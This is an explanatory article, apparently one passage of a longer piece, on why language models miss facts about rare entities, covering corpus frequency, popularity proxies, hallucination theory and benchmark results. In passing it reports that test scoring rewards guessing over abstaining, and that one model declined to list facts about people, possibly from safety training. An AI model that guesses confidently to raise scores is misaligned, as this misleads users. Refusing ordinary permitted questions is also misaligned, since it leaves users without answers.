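# Rare entities that language models do not know, and whether different models share the gaps

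## What it means for a model to know a fact about a rare entity

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, called the *pretraining corpus*. Many people now use these models to look things up, but the answers become far less reliable as the subject gets more obscure. Practically any model can say that Dante was born in Florence, but when asked where a minor organ builder was born, it may give the right answer, a wrong one or none.

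Here, an *entity* is a particular named person, place, organisation, work or event. A *fact* consists of an entity, an attribute and a value, such as (Dante, birthplace, Florence).

### How a fact gets into a model

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the word that actually followed slightly more probable. For example, if the text "the poet Dante was born in" is followed by "Florence", the adjustment raises the probability of "Florence".

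One such adjustment has very little effect. But Dante's birthplace appears in a great many documents, in many different wordings, and the adjustments accumulate until the model answers "Florence" to almost any phrasing of the question. The fact exists in the finished model only as a tendency to produce "Florence" in the right contexts, not as anything like an entry for Dante. A fact that appeared in two documents had only two small chances to create such a tendency.

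*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary text with models trained on text from which the researchers had removed identifying names. On LAMA, a collection of short factual prompts, one model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7% after ordinary training and 3.9% after training on the anonymised text. So general fluency contributes almost nothing to the score, and the name and the value have to appear in the model's training text.

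Researchers test what a model learned in training with *closed-book questions*, which the model must answer from its parameters alone, without a search engine or any supplied document. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compares ordinary question answering, where a system may consult outside text, to an open-book exam, and tests models without that text.

### How unequal the mentions are

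Suppose a corpus mentions 100,000 entities. The figures in this table are invented, but the shape is typical.

| Mentions of each entity | Number of entities | Share of all entities | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 80.2% |
| 50,000 | 190 | 0.19% | 15.2% |
| 500 | 4,800 | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 95,000 | 95% | 0.8% |

Ten entities account for four-fifths of the mentions, and 95,000 entities together account for less than one per cent. On a graph of entities ranked by mentions, the curve drops steeply and then stays close to zero for a very long stretch, called the *long tail*.

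Counts from real data show a similar but less regular pattern. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) searched Dolma, an openly available 11-terabyte pretraining corpus, for the English names of entities in a large public database. About two-thirds of the entities had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and only about 5% had more than 100,000. The counts for rare entities are probably too high, because the search matched strings of letters and so would credit an obscure person who has a common name with mentions of everyone who shares it.

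Other researchers separate rare entities from common ones by popularity. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranks entities and divides them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. For titles in the film database IMDb, with popularity measured by votes, the top group has 767 titles and the bottom group has more than 7.5 million. *LMEnt* (2025) groups Wikipedia's entities by how often hyperlinks point to them, and 99.7% fall outside the most-linked group. People don't usually pick entities at random when they write test questions. If they did, almost all the questions would be about things most people have never heard of.

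### Three ways to measure rarity, and how each can mislead

The most direct measure is the *relevant document count*, the number of corpus documents that mention both the entity in the question and the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to match names in 2.1 terabytes of text to database entries. For the question about Dante's birthplace, they then counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Counting both is necessary because when the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one was no longer correlated with whether models answered correctly.

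A document can mention both Dante and Florence without stating that Dante was born in Florence. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest did not help. They also discarded every question with a count of zero, because a zero usually meant the software had failed to match a name. This was reasonable, but it also removed any fact that really was absent from the corpus. The method also requires access to the corpus, which most commercial developers do not publish.

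Researchers therefore use *popularity proxies*, stand-ins for corpus frequency that anyone can look up. The most common is Wikipedia page views. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses them for PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of widely varying popularity, because they take almost no effort to collect and match intuition about what people discuss online.

Page views match how often entities appear in training text much less closely for the rarest entities than for entities overall. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied models whose full training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) is public. They counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the corpus and compared the ranking with page views. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation,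 was about 0.76 overall but 0.10 among the rarest entities.

The 0.76 is inflated because the 2,000 entities were only the most and least mentioned of a larger sample, and those extremes are easy to tell apart. Within the rare group, the narrow range of counts lowers any correlation, but 0.10 still means that page views hardly help to rank one obscure entity against another. Page views measure what people read about, and a news event can multiply them long after a model's training text was collected.

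The third measure is the number of facts that a database records about an entity. Sun and colleagues use it where they have no figures for votes or views. Their tail contains about 83% of entities in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, compared with 99.9% of IMDb titles. The "tail" in one study can be a much broader category than in another. Counting recorded facts can also mislead, because a bulk import can give a detailed entry to an asteroid or a hamlet that hardly anyone has written about.

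*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares measures similar to all of these on one set of entities. The number of distinct facts pointing to an entity correlated at 0.41 with how often its name occurred in a sample of Wikipedia text, and at 0.26 with page views. Page views and text frequency correlated at 0.34. These correlations are modest, although people use the measures almost interchangeably. *KGHaluBench* (2026) addresses this by merging six statistics, including views, links, article length and recorded statements, into one relevance score. A merged score is less affected by one unusual value, but it makes it harder to tell what "rare" means.

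A group of "rare" entities chosen by a proxy for rarity will contain some that the corpus covers quite well. Including them makes the comparison with famous entities less clear and will tend to make rarity look less harmful than it is.

### Famous entities with obscure facts

Rarity is a property of individual facts as well as entities, although the discussion so far has considered only entities. Dante is famous, but few of the pages that mention him name his maternal grandfather.

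*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) uses 14,837 questions to separate how common an entity is from how common a particular fact about it is. For each question, the researchers counted how often Wikipedia's article summaries gave facts about the entity, and how often they gave facts linking it to the attribute in question. George H. W. Bush is near the 90th percentile as an entity, but "George H. W. Bush, educated at" is only near the 42nd. Large models did fairly well on well-covered attributes of little-known entities, but badly when entity and attribute were both rare. Accuracy rose steadily with either count but did not rise steadily with page views.

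So rarity is a property of facts rather than entities. "Rare entity" is a convenient shorthand because most facts about an obscure person are obscure too.

### Why one answer is weak evidence

A model may answer correctly by guessing. PopQA includes attributes with few possible values, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that models often answer "red" when asked for a colour. A model can also guess a person's nationality from their name.

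Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because a model can get a fact wrong even when its parameters store it. He and colleagues found that the order of the names affected whether OLMo2-32B confirmed a true marriage. It confirmed 71% of marriages when the question put the famous spouse before the obscure one, but 45% of the same marriages with the order reversed.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if, over repeated tries, it supplies the missing piece more than half the time after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact only if it also answers each of four free-standing questions, covering two phrasings and both directions, correctly more than half the time. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not directly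 recall between a quarter and a third of them. Letting the models reason at length before answering cut the failures to 11–12%.

The failures were mostly on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth, but it directly recalled only 63% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 85% from the most-viewed. These results don't show that leading models have stored nearly everything, because the facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers favour and other websites copy. A hundred words of lead-in can also narrow down an answer, even when researchers have tried to screen out guessable ones. Models may well not have stored facts about entities that have no Wikipedia page.

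Failing to get a fact from a model after asking many times also does not prove that the fact is absent. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three smaller models. For 9% of questions, the correct answer never appeared, although a classifier using the model's internal state ranked it above every wrong answer that did. In a closed-book test, "missed" therefore means only that the model failed to give the fact.

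### Guessing and declining

After pretraining, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant through *post-training*, which uses example conversations and rewards for preferred responses. Pretraining supplies most of the factual knowledge, but post-training strongly affects what the model does when it doesn't know a fact. The model may produce a *hallucination*, a false or invented statement presented as fact, or it may *abstain*, declining to answer or outputting something like "I don't know".

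Two models from 2023 had similar accuracy but very different rates of wrong answers. Sun and colleagues invited every model to answer "unsure" when it was not confident. ChatGPT got 20.3% of the questions right, and LLaMA-33B, an openly released model from Meta, got 18.2%. But ChatGPT gave wrong answers to 14.1% of all questions, and LLaMA-33B to 80.0%. A more useful measure is the *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It was roughly 18% for ChatGPT and 98% for LLaMA-33B. Sun and colleagues suspect that post-training explains the difference.

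Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so developers who tune models for test scores end up rewarding guesses.

A model can also abstain despite knowing about an entity. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about an entity, so that the results wouldn't be limited to what prewritten questions covered. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, against at most 16 of 100 for any other kind of entity. They suspect that the empty lists for people are a side effect of safety training rather than a sign of ignorance.

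A model can state its confidence in an answer, a middle option between a flat guess and a refusal. The relevant property is then *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy will be correct.

### Two models and one question

Take an invented organ builder, Joost Hemmelrik, born in Zutphen in the Netherlands, and put the birthplace question to two models.

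| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Zutphen | Zutphen |
| One right | Zutphen | Deventer |
| Both wrong, different answers | Arnhem | Deventer |
| Both wrong, same answer | Amsterdam | Amsterdam |
| One abstains | "I don't know" | Deventer |
| Both abstain | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

If neither model answers Zutphen, the result is a *shared miss*. Only the Amsterdam row is a *shared wrong answer*, and even there the models may not have learned the same falsehood, because Amsterdam is the obvious guess for someone with a Dutch name.

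Real cases fall into several of these rows. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles, two of them with the wrong university. When asked for Kalai's birthday, a single model gave three different wrong dates in three tries, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. Giordano and Razniewski found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct architect, address and construction year for the Donald L. Conner House, an obscure listed building, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted all three and GPT-5.4 gave the wrong architect and location.

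A comparison of models from different developers should establish whether they miss the same facts, whether they give the same wrong answer when both miss a fact and answer anyway, and whether they guess or abstain on the same questions, with similar confidence. A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the next. Web corpora tend to have little information on the same subjects, so two models could share most of their gaps and still give different wrong answers. Post-training could also make one model decline to answer the same questions on which the other guesses.

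## Why theory predicts errors on facts seen once or never

There are two theoretical reasons to expect language models to fail on obscure facts. The first is statistical and explains errors on facts that never appeared in training. No corpus contains every fact, and a model that imitates its corpus closely will also produce plausible statements about whatever the corpus left out. The second is that a model has limited storage, which training fills mostly with the facts that come up most often. This explains errors on facts that appeared too rarely.

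### Estimating what a corpus left out

We can estimate how common the facts missing from a corpus are by counting the facts that appear in it only once. Alan Turing devised this method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a tiny corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for three obscure people. Three of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, so the *Good–Turing estimate* is a 30% chance that the next birthday statement from the same source concerns someone not yet in the corpus.

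To see why, we can remove each statement in turn and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They always do for Einstein and Curie but not for the three obscure people, so three times in ten the removed statement would have been new to someone who had read only the rest. Ten statements give a crude estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of statements, however the mentions are distributed.

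Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give two reasons to think that many facts appear only once, even in a corpus the size of the web. Developers work hard to remove duplicate text, and in long-tailed collections the share of items that appear once often stays roughly constant as the collection grows. The minutes of a local meeting, for example, may record things that no other page mentions.

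### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala turn this estimate into a lower limit on how often a model produces falsehoods. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that all the documents are true, and that the documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source. They also assume that plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

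The last assumption limits the theorem to *arbitrary* facts, such as birthdays or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. The theorem doesn't cover *systematic* facts, such as 17 being less than 252,395, which a model can get right by applying a rule.

Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%:

> false share of output ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − 7/√n

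Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the corpus is large and there are many possible falsehoods. The left side is the share of *everything* the model generates that is false, which differs from the hallucination rate defined earlier.

"Miscalibration" also has a special meaning here. It is a mismatch between how often the model generates a statement and how often real text contains it. If the model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a given probability have that same average frequency in real text. The comparison applies to meanings, so *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which restates the theorem, treats paraphrases as one statement.

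To see how the proof works, suppose 20% of the facts in the training text appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate implies that about 20% of future text from the same source will contain facts absent from the training text. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that are not in its training text. The model cannot distinguish the true statements of this kind from the false ones, and nearly all the possible ones are false, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

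A model could avoid these errors by only repeating statements from its training data. It would then give zero probability to statements that make up 20% of real text, so its miscalibration would be at least 20%, which is enough to reduce the lower bound on errors to zero.

The theorem uses the once-seen facts only to estimate how much is missing from the training data. It does not imply that a model gets those facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala show that their bound is close to the best possible by constructing an algorithm that stores every training fact, including those seen once, and produces falsehoods only when it goes beyond them, so failures on facts that did appear in training need another explanation.

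### A birthday example, and the way out

The 2023 theorem applies to a model that generates text without being asked questions. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues added questions and the answer "I don't know" by linking generation to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid.

Any language model can sort true statements from false ones by labeling a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues consider a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones. They prove that the model's rate of wrong answers is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes on this mixture, minus a miscalibration term and a term that is small when there are many possible errors.

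If a person's birthday never appeared in training, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes its error rate one half. Doubling that rate gives one, so the bound implies that the model will nearly always give the wrong date, which matches its actual error rate of 364/365.

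For arbitrary facts, this gives a bound based on the *singleton rate*, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% is a share of birthday statements, not of people. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million birthday statements. Twenty million people have one each, and two million better-known people share the other 80 million. The singleton rate is 20%, although 91% of the people have their birthday stated only once.

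The full formula subtracts about 0.5 percentage points because there are only 364 wrong dates, and about 1.5 points for sampling error. This leaves a minimum error rate of 18%, minus any miscalibration. With one million statements in the same proportions, the sampling term would be almost 12 points and the minimum under 8%. The 18% assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the corpus mentions it. Questions about people picked at random would produce many more errors.

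The bound applies to *base models*, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, because pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave the responses above the threshold too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training can easily reduce the mismatch until it is nearly gone. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this, as the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However, the charts measure confidence in the options A to D, which is not quite the calibration in the theorem.

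A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. "I don't know" counts as a valid response, so a model that gives it to every question makes no errors, but it is badly miscalibrated because real text rarely answers questions that way. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, in reply to some researchers and journalists who have called it inevitable. A system that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

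### Objections to the bound

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) questions whether calibration is the right standard for generating text. A model that is 70% confident in an answer can be calibrated about that confidence without giving the answer only 70% of the time. It will be right most often if it always gives its best answer.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as a guide to how models *should* behave. It has less force as an objection to the prediction about base models, since Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces this kind of calibration whether or not anyone wants it. Always choosing the best answer also does little for an unseen birthday, where the best of 365 equal options is right once in 365 times. But the method of choosing can matter a great deal if the model has learned to abstain. Suppose it gives 10% to "I don't know" and spreads 90% over the dates. Each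 date has about 0.25%, so the single most likely response is to abstain. (Real models choose word by word, so it may not work out so neatly.)

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find a different weakness in the 2023 theorem. One of its error terms stays small only if all unseen statements have the same expected frequency as well as the same chance of being true. Without the assumption of equal expected frequency, the term grows with the size of the corpus, and for a large enough corpus the bound guarantees nothing. In that case, the theorem leaves open whether more data could eliminate hallucination.

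Das and Srivastava show that making a model miscalibrated helps only if the model also stops producing statements outside its training data. They call the probability a model gives to such statements its *innovation rate*, and prove that nearly all of this probability usually falls on falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated. If the model spreads its probability widely, most of it lands on false statements because most statements are false. If it concentrates on one unseen statement, it has no basis for picking a true one.

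They also point out that the theorem defines truth in a peculiar way. A "fact" is anything that the source of the training text might contain, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement that could never appear there counts as a hallucination. This could include the correct birthday of someone who has no article.

Some experimental evidence supports the bound. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists of film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0 to about 50%. False output rose only half as much, but miscalibration rose too, and the bound is the share of facts seen once minus miscalibration.

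They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. In one small Transformer (the type of network behind current language models), repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The direction of the main effect agrees with the theorem, but the theorem can't explain why the timing matters.

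The theorem's least realistic assumption is probably that the training text gives no hints. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that many facts have a mild systematic component, and a name like Joost Hemmelrik makes some birthplaces more likely than others. Such hints let a model guess better than the theorem allows.

### Limited room

Kalai and Vempala noticed that their theorem does not explain why models invent books and articles, a notorious type of hallucination. Most real publications appear in several places, such as indexes, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so a large corpus is missing few of them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

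Capacity can be measured in *bits*. One bit can store the answer to one yes-or-no question, and nine bits can identify one of 512 possibilities. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses founding years as an example. An institution founded between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible founding years, so storing the right one takes about nine bits. General knowledge can narrow the range somewhat, but no rule gives the exact year.

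Experiments suggest that models store two to four bits per parameter. At two bits, a model with a billion parameters could store about 220 million founding years if it stored nothing else, not even grammar or which institution each year belongs to. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. In the paper's experiments, a model trained on 10% more facts than its estimated limit had not stored them all after up to 3,000 passes through the data.

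Storing a university's founding year takes the same nine bits whether the university is famous or obscure, but the famous one's year comes up far more often in training, so storing it prevents more prediction errors. A model that makes the best use of its capacity will therefore store the most frequent facts that fit and leave out the rest, which creates a *frequency cutoff*. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes roughly this pattern in experiments. Models fitted frequent data better than rare data, and larger models fitted more of the rare data. When every item was equally frequent, prediction error hardly fell as model size increased until a critical capacity, and then dropped sharply.

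### From a cutoff to a logarithm

A few assumptions are enough to turn the cutoff into a prediction about accuracy:

1. Every fact takes the same number of bits, b.
2. A model with P parameters has cP bits available for these facts, where c is a constant.
3. The model stores the most-mentioned facts first, perfectly, and gets all the others wrong.
4. The fact ranked k-th by mentions has 1/k as many mentions as the top one. This pattern is called *Zipf's law*.
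5. People ask about each fact as often as the corpus mentions it.

From the first two assumptions, the model stores K = cP/b facts. If there are M facts in total, its accuracy is the share of all mentions that belong to the top K:

> accuracy = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

A sum of this form is close to the natural logarithm of its last denominator, so:

> accuracy ≈ ln K ÷ ln M = (ln P + ln(c/b)) ÷ ln M

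Making the model ten times larger adds the same amount to ln P each time, and therefore the same number of percentage points to accuracy. For ten million institutions, with nine bits per founding year, the exact sums give:

| Bits available for founding years | Years stored | Accuracy, questions follow mentions | Accuracy, institutions picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 58.6% | 0.1% |
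| 900,000 | 100,000 | 72.4% | 1% |
| 9 million | 1 million | 86.2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 10 million | 100% | 100% |

In the third column, each tenfold increase in size adds 13.8 points. The fourth column shows how much the results depend on the fifth assumption. If the questions are about institutions picked at random, accuracy is directly proportional to size, not logarithmic in it.

Li also derives a logarithm, but less rigorously. Li argues that the number of facts above a cutoff grows logarithmically as the cutoff moves, but under a power law it grows as a power. The conclusion can still hold for Li's test, which has equal numbers of questions in seven tiers of obscurity. If each tier is rarer than the last by a similar factor, each tenfold increase in model size moves the cutoff by about the same number of tiers.

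The gains in the table also depend on the fourth assumption. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimate that mentions of scholarly concepts fall off more steeply, as 1/k^1.23. With that exponent, the three tenfold steps would add only 4.4, 2.6 and 1.5 percentage points, because the smallest model would already cover 91% of mentions.

Smith and colleagues prefer an account with no fixed number of slots, in which facts are stored in overlapping patterns that interfere with each other. More mentions strengthen a fact's signal, more parameters reduce the interference, and the language model recalls the fact if its signal is stronger than the interference. This account also produces a cutoff, but the share of facts recalled grows as a power of model size. They convert this share into a quality score with an S-shaped curve, which is close to a straight line against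 the logarithm of model size only in its middle part. They say they chose the curve for convenience and did not derive it.

So the logarithm is a reasonable approximation over a limited range, given a suitable mix of questions, but it does not follow from limited capacity alone. The interference account has an advantage over a hard cutoff because it allows for facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues found such facts to be common even in leading models.

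### Seen, but stored badly

The third assumption, that a model stores each fact perfectly or not at all, is also too simple. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, let the model store facts approximately and separate two sources of error. The model can only guess at facts it never saw, while its minimum error on facts it did see depends on how many bits it has for each.

By Wang and colleagues' formula, a model with nine bits for each institution can get every founding year right if there are 512 equally likely years. With 4.5 bits each, even the best possible method gets about 39% wrong, although all the years were in the training data. They assume that the facts have no patterns. Real facts have some, and each one reduces the number of independent things to store.

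Limited memory can also produce confident errors. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a model that has seen every true statement and has to tell true statements from false ones. True statements are rare and follow no pattern. If the model retains two bits per fact and accepts every true statement, it must also accept at least a quarter of the false ones. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) similarly finds that the most efficient use of a fixed memory is to give all the facts high confidence, and some non-facts the same high confidence.

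This means that abstention sacrifices more correct answers than the statistical argument suggested. A stricter threshold reduces errors, but it also makes the model reject more true statements. By the formula of Xu and colleagues, if the same model accepts only half of the true statements, the minimum share of false ones it accepts falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 64. A model with too little capacity can't abstain on exactly the facts it hasn't stored, because keeping track of which facts those are also takes capacity.

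### What this implies for two models

Both arguments predict that models trained on similar text will have similar gaps in their knowledge. The statistical argument predicts this even if the models share no training documents. Suppose two developers draw separate corpora from the same source. A fact that averages ten mentions per corpus will almost never be missing from either, but one that averages a tenth of a mention will be missing from about 90% of corpora. So if such a fact is missing from the first corpus, there is about a 90% chance that the second lacks it too. Real web corpora also overlap, which makes shared gaps more likely.

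The capacity argument predicts that gaps will be nested, meaning that a smaller model will lack every fact a larger one lacks, if both models store facts in the same order. Differences in training data would make the nesting less exact, since a developer who includes more scientific papers, for example, changes which facts are frequent.

Both arguments bound only the total number of errors, so neither predicts that the models will give the same wrong answer. If two models each pick a wrong birthday at random, they will agree once in 364 times on average. Real agreement could be much higher where there is an obvious guess, such as Amsterdam for Hemmelrik, but the statistical theorem assumes there are no such hints, so it can't be used to estimate how much higher.

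## How accuracy falls with rarity, and how far model size helps

If models store the most frequent facts first, accuracy should fall as facts get rarer and rise roughly with the logarithm of model size. Tests of real models since 2022 support both predictions. The measured steepness of the fall depends heavily on how a test defines rarity and mistakes.

### Accuracy and document counts

Kandpal and colleagues compared models' answers with the models' training text. They used two standard question collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and two model families with public training corpora: BLOOM, with up to 176 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with up to 20 billion. Each prompt contained four solved examples followed by the question. They grouped the questions by relevant document count into bands, such as 10 to 100 documents, and calculated accuracy in each band.

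On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25% at about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% at about 10,000, or roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. The curves were similar for the other models and for Natural Questions. Few of the questions were about very obscure facts, though. Many TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, presumably because people write trivia questions about things they expect someone to know.

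Models' lower accuracy on rare questions does not seem to be due to those questions being harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by measuring how well people did on Natural Questions. Five annotators had answered each question with the relevant text in front of them, and the researchers scored each annotator against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when they received the right paragraph. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about rare entities tend to be simpler and that the articles about them are shorter.

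The rare questions were therefore not harder to understand. They may still have been harder to guess, but the annotators' results would not show this because they had no need to guess. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model without the documents, which gives better evidence that the documents themselves matter.

### Accuracy and popularity

On PopQA, the test based on Wikipedia page views, accuracy also falls as entities get less popular. Its creators concluded that larger models improved mainly on the popular entities, but Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped a lot on rare questions too. The results may differ because the questions do, since a "rare" question in a trivia collection can be about something fairly well known.

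Sun and colleagues wrote 18,171 questions for Head-to-Tail from 423 templates, with equal numbers about head, torso and tail entities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and subject | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all questions | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4, films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4, books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, academic research | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
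| GPT-4, general (DBpedia) | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, all questions | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 |

Accuracy falls most steeply with rarity for films and much less steeply in DBpedia. But the DBpedia tail is a far broader category than the film tail, so the two rows aren't directly comparable.

Even for the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 was right only 46% of the time, which fits the earlier point that famous entities have obscure facts. When Sun and colleagues sorted the DBpedia questions by how common the *attribute* was, GPT-4 scored 42.9% on the more common attributes and 36.8% on the rarest, but ChatGPT did slightly better on the rarest. Attribute frequency is a weaker measure than the entity-and-attribute counts of Maekawa and colleagues, because an attribute can be common overall but rarely stated for a particular entity.

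GPT-4 was less accurate on tail questions than on head questions, but it also gave fewer wrong answers because it more often declined to answer. Its wrong answers fell from 23.3% of all head questions to 15.9% of all tail questions, while Llama 2's rose from 30.3% to 38.6%.

### Shared names

In Head-to-Tail, GPT-4 named the wrong author for *Choke*, a book published in 1996. Stuart Woods wrote it, but GPT-4 answered Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The question included the year to prevent this confusion.

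Many tests don't include details that distinguish between entities with the same name. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found in *LongTailQA* that 8–30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar collections refer to entities whose names are not unique. Rewriting the questions to identify the right entity improved accuracy by up to 24.7%. Systems that searched for documents gained considerably more than models answering from memory, so ambiguity probably explains less of the fall in accuracy when models answer from memory.

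The problem is worse for more obscure entities. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) counted 3,293 non-unique names among about 41,000 rivers with English Wikipedia articles; for example, eight rivers are named Colorado River.

Common names may also make facts harder to learn. After controlling for citations, Li found that models recognised 22.6% of computer scientists with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with unusual names. Rewording a question can't fix this if the training text doesn't make clear which person it is about.

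### Long answers from newer models

People often ask chatbots for descriptions as well as single facts. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two small open models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, which they divided into head, torso and tail by page views. An automatic checker then split each response into about 25 to 30 statements and checked whether the entity's Wikipedia article supported each one.

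For GPT-5, the share of supported statements fell from 74% for famous ("head") rivers to 50% for obscure ("tail") ones, from 88% to 63% for disasters, and from 77% to 63% for cars. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it fell from 58% to 25% for rivers. GPT-5's accuracy on obscure rivers came within 8 points of the smaller model's accuracy on famous ones, but was still 24 points below its own accuracy on famous rivers.

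Some of that loss may come from the checker. A short article about an obscure river omits many true things, so the checker can mark a correct statement as unsupported. When Braslavski and colleagues also let the checker use other Wikipedia pages, GPT-5's gap between famous and obscure rivers shrank from 24 points to 13, mostly because the score for famous rivers fell from 74% to 66%. More evidence can't make a true statement false, so the checker must have made mistakes in at least one of the two conditions, and the real size of the gap is uncertain.

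River lengths avoid this problem, because the researchers could compare the responses with Wikidata, a public database. Llama's average error rose from 7% for head rivers to 63% for tail rivers, and GPT-5's from 10% to 17%. Percentages exaggerate the difference a little, since famous rivers tend to be longer, but the errors also grew in kilometres, from a typical 51 km to 99 km for GPT-5. Accuracy therefore does fall with rarity, but much less for GPT-5 than for the small models.

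Giordano and Razniewski collected open-ended lists of facts from a model about 600 entities, which they divided into three groups by how many statements Wikidata had about each entity. They measured *recall*, the share of facts in a set of reference documents that the model listed, and *precision*, the share of the listed facts that the documents supported.

GPT-5.4's recall was 34% in the two less popular groups and 47% in the most popular one. Its precision fell as popularity rose, from 69% to 64% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open model, both measures rose with popularity. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed at about 9% in all three groups.

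GPT-5.4's precision may have fallen because of the instructions, which said that a very popular subject might need 50 to 100 facts and a less popular one only 5 or 10. A model that lists many facts about a famous person will include lesser-known details that are less certain or harder to check. The unsupported facts also weren't necessarily false. In the main experiment of the same study, the references contradicted only 7% of the facts that 20 models listed, and neither supported nor contradicted another 44%.

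Even the least popular entities were not very obscure. Each had at least ten Wikidata statements and an article of at least 2,000 characters, which may be why recall hardly differed between the two least popular groups.

### How much size helps

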